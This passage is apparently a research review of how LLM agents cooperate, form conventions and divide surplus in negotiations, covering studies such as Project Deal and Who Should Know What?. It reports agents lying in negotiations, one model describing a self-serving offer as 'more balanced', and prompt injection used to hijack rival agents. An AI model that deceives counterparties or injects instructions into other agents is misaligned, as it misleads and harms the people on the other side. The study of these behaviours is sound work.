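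The researchers ran seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, for up to 50 rounds. They gave agents selfish beliefs, altruistic beliefs or a mixture at the start, in phrases such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". When fish regrew slowly, starting with altruistic beliefs helped groups of larger models last longer, but groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. When fish regrew quickly, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too few fish and starved. DeepSeek-R1's groups often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, and those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o about 30. In that environment, the model explained 28% of the variation in survival and the starting beliefs only 2%.

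Gupta and colleagues then removed one or both of the ways agents could influence one another. Across the three models they tested, groups that could neither learn from peers nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from peers lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Learning from peers can spread overfishing, because the agents that take the most look successful until the stock runs out. But voting alone didn't help every model. GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models.

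This experiment tests cooperation rather than fairness, because its two measures, survival time and efficiency, don't show how many fish each agent caught. Suppose five agents each need half a fish per round to survive, and the lake can yield five fish per round indefinitely. One agent could take three and leave half a fish for each of the others. The group would survive as long and be as efficient as one in which each agent took one fish. The experiment also required agents to propose and vote on a rule, so the group was certain to have a norm, and only its content came from the models.

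### Giving over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied what happens when successful agents pass on their strategies. In their donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them can give units to a partner, who receives twice the amount given. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so giving benefits the donor only if others learn of it. Each donor sees what its partner gave last time, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

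Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little and groups of GPT-4o became less generous. In a sample of the agents' strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% to 62% of its units, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. Only three of Claude's five runs succeeded. First-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold below which a group becomes mutually selfish. Five runs are too few to locate one, but the results varied enough that a single run can badly misrepresent a model.

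Allowing punishment helped only some models. When donors could give up units to destroy twice as many of their partner's, Gemini's agents did so in 14% of encounters and made the group much poorer. Claude's groups became somewhat richer, although its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or roughly four in 7,200. Either the possibility of punishment discouraged selfishness, or the improvement was partly luck.

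Agents that give even to selfish partners can drift into a generous group, just as lenient responders can drift into a fair one. Selfish newcomers can then exploit those givers.

Vallinder and Hughes measure success by average wealth, which reflects how much agents cooperate but not how fairly they divide what they have. If nobody gives anything, every agent finishes with 10 units, so the least cooperative group possible is also perfectly equal.

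### Agreeing on a name

Coordination is even simpler because the players have no conflict of interest. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

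Tests of single agents would not have predicted which letter the groups adopted. With no memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose between Q and M about equally often. By its third interaction it chose M 56% of the time, because it responded differently to the same successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. Interaction amplified the difference until whole groups usually settled on M. A model that shows no preference between two ways of dividing a resource when tested alone might likewise develop one in a group.

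The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. The 2% figure was for groups of 48, where one committed agent was enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents.

Conventions about dividing resources might be harder to overturn, because somebody usually loses from the change. An agent loses nothing by switching from Q to M in the naming game, but it does lose by switching from half of a resource to 30%. The naming game therefore shows that language models can form conventions and how fragile some of them are, but it doesn't test whether the models would choose fair ones.

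*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) includes a game with some conflict of interest. Two players who cannot communicate assign each disc on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the named player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 points on average when matched with choices recorded from people, who earned 32.0. That is close to an even split, but the model performed much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player, so the result could reflect a preference for equality or a convention. A board on which the nearer-player rule gives one side 70% of the value would separate the two explanations, because a model with a preference for equality should try to depart from the rule.

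### A protocol for testing stability

To test whether a fairness norm is stable, researchers first need a group that has one. They could let six agents divide machine-hours over many rounds, allow them to refuse proposals, and record every proposal, refusal and final share. They also have to decide beforehand whether to compare the hours each agent receives or the progress it makes. They should measure shares over several rounds as well as in single ones, because if two agents take turns receiving all the hours, each round looks completely unequal even though their shares are equal over two rounds.

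Once the group has settled, researchers can save every agent's memory and start each test from a copy. They should also run an untouched copy for comparison, so that they don't mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the test. The whole group counts as one observation, because its members influence one another. If a norm survives in all ten groups tested, the true survival rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

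| Test | What researchers have run | What is missing for fair division |
|---|---|---|
| Remove memory | *SCARCE* compared agents with and without it; Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record of past gifts | Erasing memory after a group has settled |
| Add newcomers | Vallinder and Hughes replaced half the group each generation | Newcomers who have read no advice |
| Mix models | None of the four group studies did this | Groups with varying shares of each model |
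| Insert a selfish agent | Ashery and colleagues added committed minorities; Gupta and colleagues mixed selfish and altruistic starts | A selfish agent in a group that divides evenly |
| Announce the last round | None of the four group studies did this | Groups told when their dealings will end |

If agents keep dividing evenly after all their memories are erased, the habit comes from the model, not the group's history. If they stop, researchers can test what the agents needed to remember by erasing only some of it. Erasing the record of who did what but keeping the agreed rules should end favours, while erasing the rules but keeping the record should end arbitrary tie-breaks. In the donor game, showing agents only their partner's last gift weakened cooperation among Claude agents and stopped it from emerging among Gemini agents.

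Researchers should add newcomers to the group, telling some nothing, others the rule, and the rest both the rule and what happened to agents that broke it. Telling newcomers the rule may make them less likely to follow it. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) gave three models a one-shot game in which a player should cooperate if fewer than two-thirds of the others do, and otherwise leave the work to them. When told only how many people in the community approved of cooperating, the models tended to cooperate less as approval rose. When also told to value conformity, they tended to cooperate more.

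Newcomers could exploit a fair division in this way if they joined an ultimatum game whose responders have become lenient, but not if they joined a demand game where everyone claims half. *SCARCE* and the common-pool study leave changes in membership to future work.

Researchers can replace one agent at a time with a different model and see when the shares change. Groups built from a single model probably make agreement look easier than it is, since Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate better. Affonso's models played one another, but only in pairs. Each mixture needs one version in which agents can see which models the others run and one in which they can't, because a model's name could become the kind of label that keeps an unequal division in place. *SCARCE* raises the related concern that coalitions of advanced models could shut out cheaper models and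 disadvantage the people who use them.

The simplest selfish agent to insert into the group is one that always claims 70 out of 100. By the same arithmetic as in Axtell and colleagues' model, agents that care only about their own payoff should keep claiming 50 until 40% of their opponents claim 70, then switch to claiming 30. The naming-game results suggest that language models could switch at a much lower or much higher percentage.

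A subtler selfish agent would accept favours without returning them, or pretend to be close to its deadline. Researchers should measure whether it ends up with more than the others, because if it does, developers who copy the best performer would spread its behaviour. They should also check whether the other agents later rank it lower or refuse its proposals. Either response would be evidence of sanctions, which *SCARCE* does not provide.

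Announcing the last round would show which fair arrangements depend on agents expecting further rounds. Vallinder and Hughes hid the number of rounds so that agents could not adjust their behaviour at the end. An agent that expects the other to claim half has no reason to change its own claim in the last round. Taking turns is more likely to break down, because the agent due to give way gains nothing by doing so in the last round. Nor is there any gain then in refusing a low offer to get a better one later. Some groups should learn the number of rounds at the start, and others should learn that a round is the last only when it begins. If fairness breaks down early in the first set of groups but lasts until the final round in the second, the agents are reasoning backwards from the end.

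## Measuring who gains when AI agents trade for people

Agents that buy and sell for people usually can't see the total gain they are dividing, whereas agents that share a machine can all see how many hours there are to divide. The gain from a trade depends on the lowest price the seller would take and the highest price the buyer would pay. Recent experiments show that the way agents divide it depends on which model represents each side, what information the agents have and who can make the last offer. Some splits are nearly equal, but several leading models take nearly everything when the rules allow it.

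### A surplus that neither side can see

In an experiment with AI agents that traded for Anthropic's employees, the same used folding bike sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another. Suppose the seller would accept no less than $30 and the buyer would pay up to $100. Any price between these limits leaves both better off. Their combined gain, the surplus, is $70 at every such price, and the price only determines how they split it. At $65 each side gains $35, while at $38 the seller gains $8, or 11% of the surplus, and the buyer gains $62.

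Those limits are invented, and with different limits the same $65 could be a very uneven split.

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Surplus | Price that splits it equally | Seller's share at $65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $100 | $70 | $65 | 50% |
| $60 | $100 | $40 | $80 | 13% |
| $0 | $70 | $70 | $35 | 93% |

An outsider who sees only the price can't tell these cases apart, and neither can the agents, since each knows at most its own client's limit.

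Asking both sides for their limits doesn't solve the problem, because each can gain by misstating them. Suppose the agents agree to trade halfway between the stated limits, and the seller would accept $30. A buyer who would pay $100 but says $60 brings the price down from $65 to $45. If the seller also exaggerates and says $70, the stated limits no longer overlap, and the two lose the whole surplus. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result that no form of decentralised bargaining with private information can guarantee both that each side does best by being honest and that every worthwhile trade goes through.

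A trader's limit also depends on their alternatives. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) considers a seller that negotiates with several buyers whose budgets it can't see. If a second buyer would pay $60 for the bike, the first has to beat $60 rather than $30, and the price that splits the surplus equally rises from $65 to $80. To find out who gained, researchers therefore either assign the limits themselves or have agents sell the same item several times and compare the prices.

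### Similar totals, different bargaining

Qian and colleagues assigned the limits in a trading game that 216 people played in groups of three. They then gave language models and specially programmed agents the same starting positions. Each player begins with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Over nine turns, players propose swaps, which the other two can accept or reject.

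Suppose two players each value a green chip at $0.50, but one values a blue chip at $0.20 and the other values it at $0.90. If the first player trades a blue chip for a green one, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. If the first player had valued blue at $0.45 instead, they would have gained only $0.05, while the second player's gain would be the same. Both trades look even because each player gives up one chip and gets one back. A player who wants to be fair but doesn't know the other's valuations can therefore propose a trade that looks even, but can't tell how evenly it divides the gains.

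With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible surplus and the language-model agents achieved 62%. People's proposals looked fairer but were refused more often. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left the other copies a substantial gain, and they usually accepted. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved less of the surplus than GPT-4o.

The programmed agents did best, with 74% to 80% across the versions of the game, although they proposed self-serving trades that the others often rejected. These agents are Bayesian. Each starts with every possible set of values for the other players and rules out those that conflict with what the others accept or refuse. A refusal used up a turn, but it helped them narrow down what the others valued. Their success shows that a group can trade efficiently without anyone trying to be fair.

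Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player in the same group. GPT-4o lost little by making concessions when the other players were equally generous, but it could lose a lot against the self-serving Bayesian agents. Such losses wouldn't appear in the total surplus, which would be the same if one player in each group took most of it. The two language models date from 2024, so their concessions are weak evidence about newer models.

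### Stronger models and better prices

The two bike prices come from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market, and people carried out the deals from one of them. Every agent in that copy ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

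Comparing prices for the same item showed who gained without requiring anyone's price limits. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect was roughly an eighth of the mean price of about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The difference between buyers looks larger in the raw averages, where Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 and Opus buyers $18.63. By the same-item estimate, the buyer's model accounts for less than half of that difference.

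The people with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If the model had made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this favourable to Opus would still have occurred about 17% of the time. People also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint and each end meaning that the deal was unfair to one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

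Those ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. If the ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, an agent that overcharges when it sells and underpays when it buys will average close to 4. Rating Opus's sales and purchases separately would avoid this problem. People also could not know the other side's limit, so they could judge whether a price seemed reasonable but not how much of the surplus they had received.

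Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller effect in retail, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more. A small change in price can still shift a large share of the surplus. If a $1,000 phone sells with a surplus of $100, paying 2% more costs the buyer $20, a fifth of that surplus.

In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale said it gave some of the clearest answers yet about which model comes out ahead, but named neither the models nor the winner in the announcement, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The analysis is probably the April paper by Bergemann and colleagues at Yale, which also covered 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. But a tournament ranks agents by what they win, so even a clear winner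 wouldn't show whether any agent took less than it could have for the sake of an equal split.

General ability may not predict the winner very well either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A model's developer was a more reliable predictor of who gained than its capability ranking. "Stronger" in *Project Deal* may therefore mean better at bargaining, or just less inclined to concede, rather than more intelligent.

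### Warmth, patience and asking prices

Clients can also influence the split by telling their agents how to bargain. Some of Anthropic's employees asked for friendly negotiators and others for aggressive ones. Sellers who wanted aggressive agents got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices, the chance of selling or what buyers paid. Since an asking price is also an instruction, the result suggests that naming a figure matters more than asking for a tough style, though people may have asked more for better items.

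In the supply-chain negotiations, by contrast, the researchers varied how patient the prompt told each agent to be, and this accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the value of a deal. Delay reduced that value, and a patient agent could wait for a better offer while the other side lost by waiting. Aggressive wording gives an agent no such advantage, which may be why it had so little effect in *Project Deal*.

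A client who asks for a patient agent may get a larger share of the surplus, but delay leaves less for the two sides to divide. Agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay wiped out between 21% and 34% of the largest possible surplus.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of instructions by inviting people to write prompts for negotiating agents and running over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, which many entrants had expected to win. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations more often ended without one.

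This result is encouraging for pleasant negotiation, but it is little evidence of fairness, because a friendly agent can still take most of the surplus. The entrants also wrote whole prompts, so those who asked for warmth may have given better advice in other ways. Some of the effective tactics were far from friendly, including prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains hidden or misleading instructions meant to take control of the other.

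### When agents know each other's limits

An agent may not even know its own client well. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees in six offices gave away books, each agent learned its client's tastes from a five-minute chat. It then ranked pairs of books as the client did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their clients. Across dozens of reruns of the trades, the choice of model again affected results more than the instructions did.

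Giving agents more information about each other has less predictable effects. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), ten models each bargained with a copy of themselves over a single item and were told to maximise their own gains. In one condition, each agent knew its own limit and whether a profitable deal existed. In another, each agent knew both limits and could therefore calculate the equal split.

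The researchers scored each deal by how evenly it divided the surplus. If the seller's share is s, the score is 4s(1 − s), which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side gets everything. The table gives the average scores when both limits were known and the split that would produce each score.

| Model | Two messages | Equivalent split | Six messages | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 | 99.5–0.5 | 0.83 | 71–29 |
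| GPT-6 Sol | 0.06 | 98–2 | 0.83 | 71–29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.24 | 94–6 | 0.92 | 64–36 |

When the agents exchange only two messages, one names a price and the other accepts or rejects it, which makes this the ultimatum game. In the deals they completed, these models behaved much as backward induction predicts, unlike people, who offer about 40%. GPT-5.1 was just as extreme, with its sellers getting 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Sellers averaged 49% over the two cases, so the average alone would have made the outcome look almost perfectly fair.

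The more even six-message results are harder to explain. The agent that moves first also makes the last offer, because the sixth message can only accept or reject the fifth. Waiting doesn't reduce the gains to be split, so a first mover that reasoned backwards from the end would hold out for nearly everything, as it does with two messages. Some models did exploit this advantage. Grok 4.7's sellers still got 98.7% when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. GPT-5.1 used the last possible offer in 57% of its negotiations when it knew both limits, and in about three-quarters of those offers it demanded more than it had demanded before.

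GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 settled on much more even terms, but a general norm of equal division can't be the reason, since it should have applied with two messages as well. Perhaps the chance to make a counteroffer gave the second agent bargaining power, or the first agent didn't think ahead to the end of the bargaining. Researchers could help separate these explanations by reminding the first agent, just before its last offer, that the second agent can no longer counter.

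Hiding the limits made GPT-5.1's two-message deals more even, and self-interest can account for that too. Suppose a seller with a limit of $40 knows only that the buyer's limit is somewhere between $40 and $100, with every value equally likely. A buyer accepts a price of P with probability (100 − P)/60, so the seller expects to gain

(P − 40)(100 − P)/60

which is highest at $70. Half of the buyers refuse. In the completed deals, the seller gains $30 out of a surplus of $30 to $60, which is 69% on average. GPT-5.1's sellers got 68.8% when they moved first and knew only that a deal was possible. The close match is partly luck, because the researchers selected the limits instead of drawing them at random. Still, a selfish agent that can't see how far it can push has good reason to ask for less.

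When the limits are private, however, some profitable deals fail. With four messages, revealing the limits raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24 as the typical split went from roughly 70–30 to 94–6. With six messages, revealing the limits improved the overall score, which counts failed negotiations as zero, for seven of the ten models.

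In auctions, full information more often reduced the gains from trade. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price simultaneously, and the rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest. When agents knew everyone's limits, sellers asked for more, and buyers from most models bid less. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64% of the possible gains, down from 95%, and groups of Grok 4.7 agents achieved 62%, down from 97%.

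The auction resembles the Nash demand game. If a buyer would pay $100 and a seller would take $40, there is $60 to divide. If the buyer bids $60 and the seller asks $80, each claims $40 of it, so the trade fails. A convention of naming the halfway price, $70, would have let the trade go through, and with full information both agents could have worked out that price. Competition with other traders complicates the comparison, but losses this large suggest that these models share no such convention, at least when instructed to maximise their own gains.

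Exact information helped all ten models find better proposals when two agents bartered ten kinds of resource, because there were so many possible exchanges. With only two resources, exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum. In the markets where the second agent had more scope to exploit the first, the second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Agents didn't always describe their demands honestly. GPT-5.1 called one counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised the model's own share from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal.

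Differences in skill, instructions, information and move order can therefore all produce unequal splits. When splits became more even, an agent usually had a practical reason to demand less, such as not knowing the other side's limit or facing a possible counteroffer. Erdogan and colleagues gave every agent a selfish goal, so their results don't rule out a fairness norm too weak to override that goal. Repeating the two-message game with instructions that describe only the item and the limits would test for such a norm.

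### Fairness and loyalty to a client

Many clients would also want their agents to have a selfish goal. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without taking unfair advantage of the other side. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes this kind of negotiation, in which two agents agree on the price of a used bike without checking with their owners.

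The argument for loyalty is that the agent is spending its client's money. If a buyer's agent could get the bike for $40 but offers $65 to be fair, it gives away $25 that its client never agreed to give. It also can't be sure $65 is fair, because it doesn't know the seller's limit. A seller who falsely claimed a limit of $60 would persuade it to pay $80. An agent known to aim for equal splits would attract such claims, just as agents with guilt and no envy attract low offers. On this view, the other side should rely on its own agent for protection.

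That protection is weak when one side has a much better agent, and the people in *Project Deal* who had the worse agent mostly couldn't tell. An agent's loyalty to its client also doesn't always mean getting the best price. One participant told Claude that the other traders were coworkers and that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". People often give more than they have to when they bargain for themselves, so an agent that always pushes for the best price may misrepresent its client.

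When everyone sends a tough agent, a person who buys about as often as they sell gains nothing on average from the harder bargaining, and loses whenever a deal fails. In the auctions, that kind of pressure reduced the gains of Claude Opus 5.5's groups by about a third. Each client would still prefer a tough agent, whatever the others send, provided it closes enough deals. Companies that supply agents to both sides have a clearer reason to moderate them, because any gain one customer makes from a higher price is a loss to another.

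Letting clients decide what their agents bargain for seems the best default. An agent could ask whether its client wants the best price, an even split where it can estimate one, or good relations with the other side. This keeps the agent loyal to its client, but it protects the other party only if the client chooses restraint. Some rules should therefore apply whatever the client wants, including a rule against lying. An agent can keep its client's limit secret without lying about it, but current agents often lie. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, recorded lie rates of 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

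Banning agents from lying wouldn't make outcomes equal, and neither would making them less loyal to their clients. Stanford HAI describes a case in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. The agent failed its client, and there was no sign that it was trying to be fair to the seller.

Market rules can affect outcomes more than the restraint of individual agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that agent markets could worsen inequality and discuss auctions designed to allocate resources fairly. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that received information about both sides and proposed exchanges, which the agents could accept or refuse. With full information, the mediator came close to the largest possible total gain. In the same markets, direct negotiation had worked better with less information.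 The mediator's goal was a high total gain rather than an equal division, so a designer who wanted fair splits would have to add that goal.
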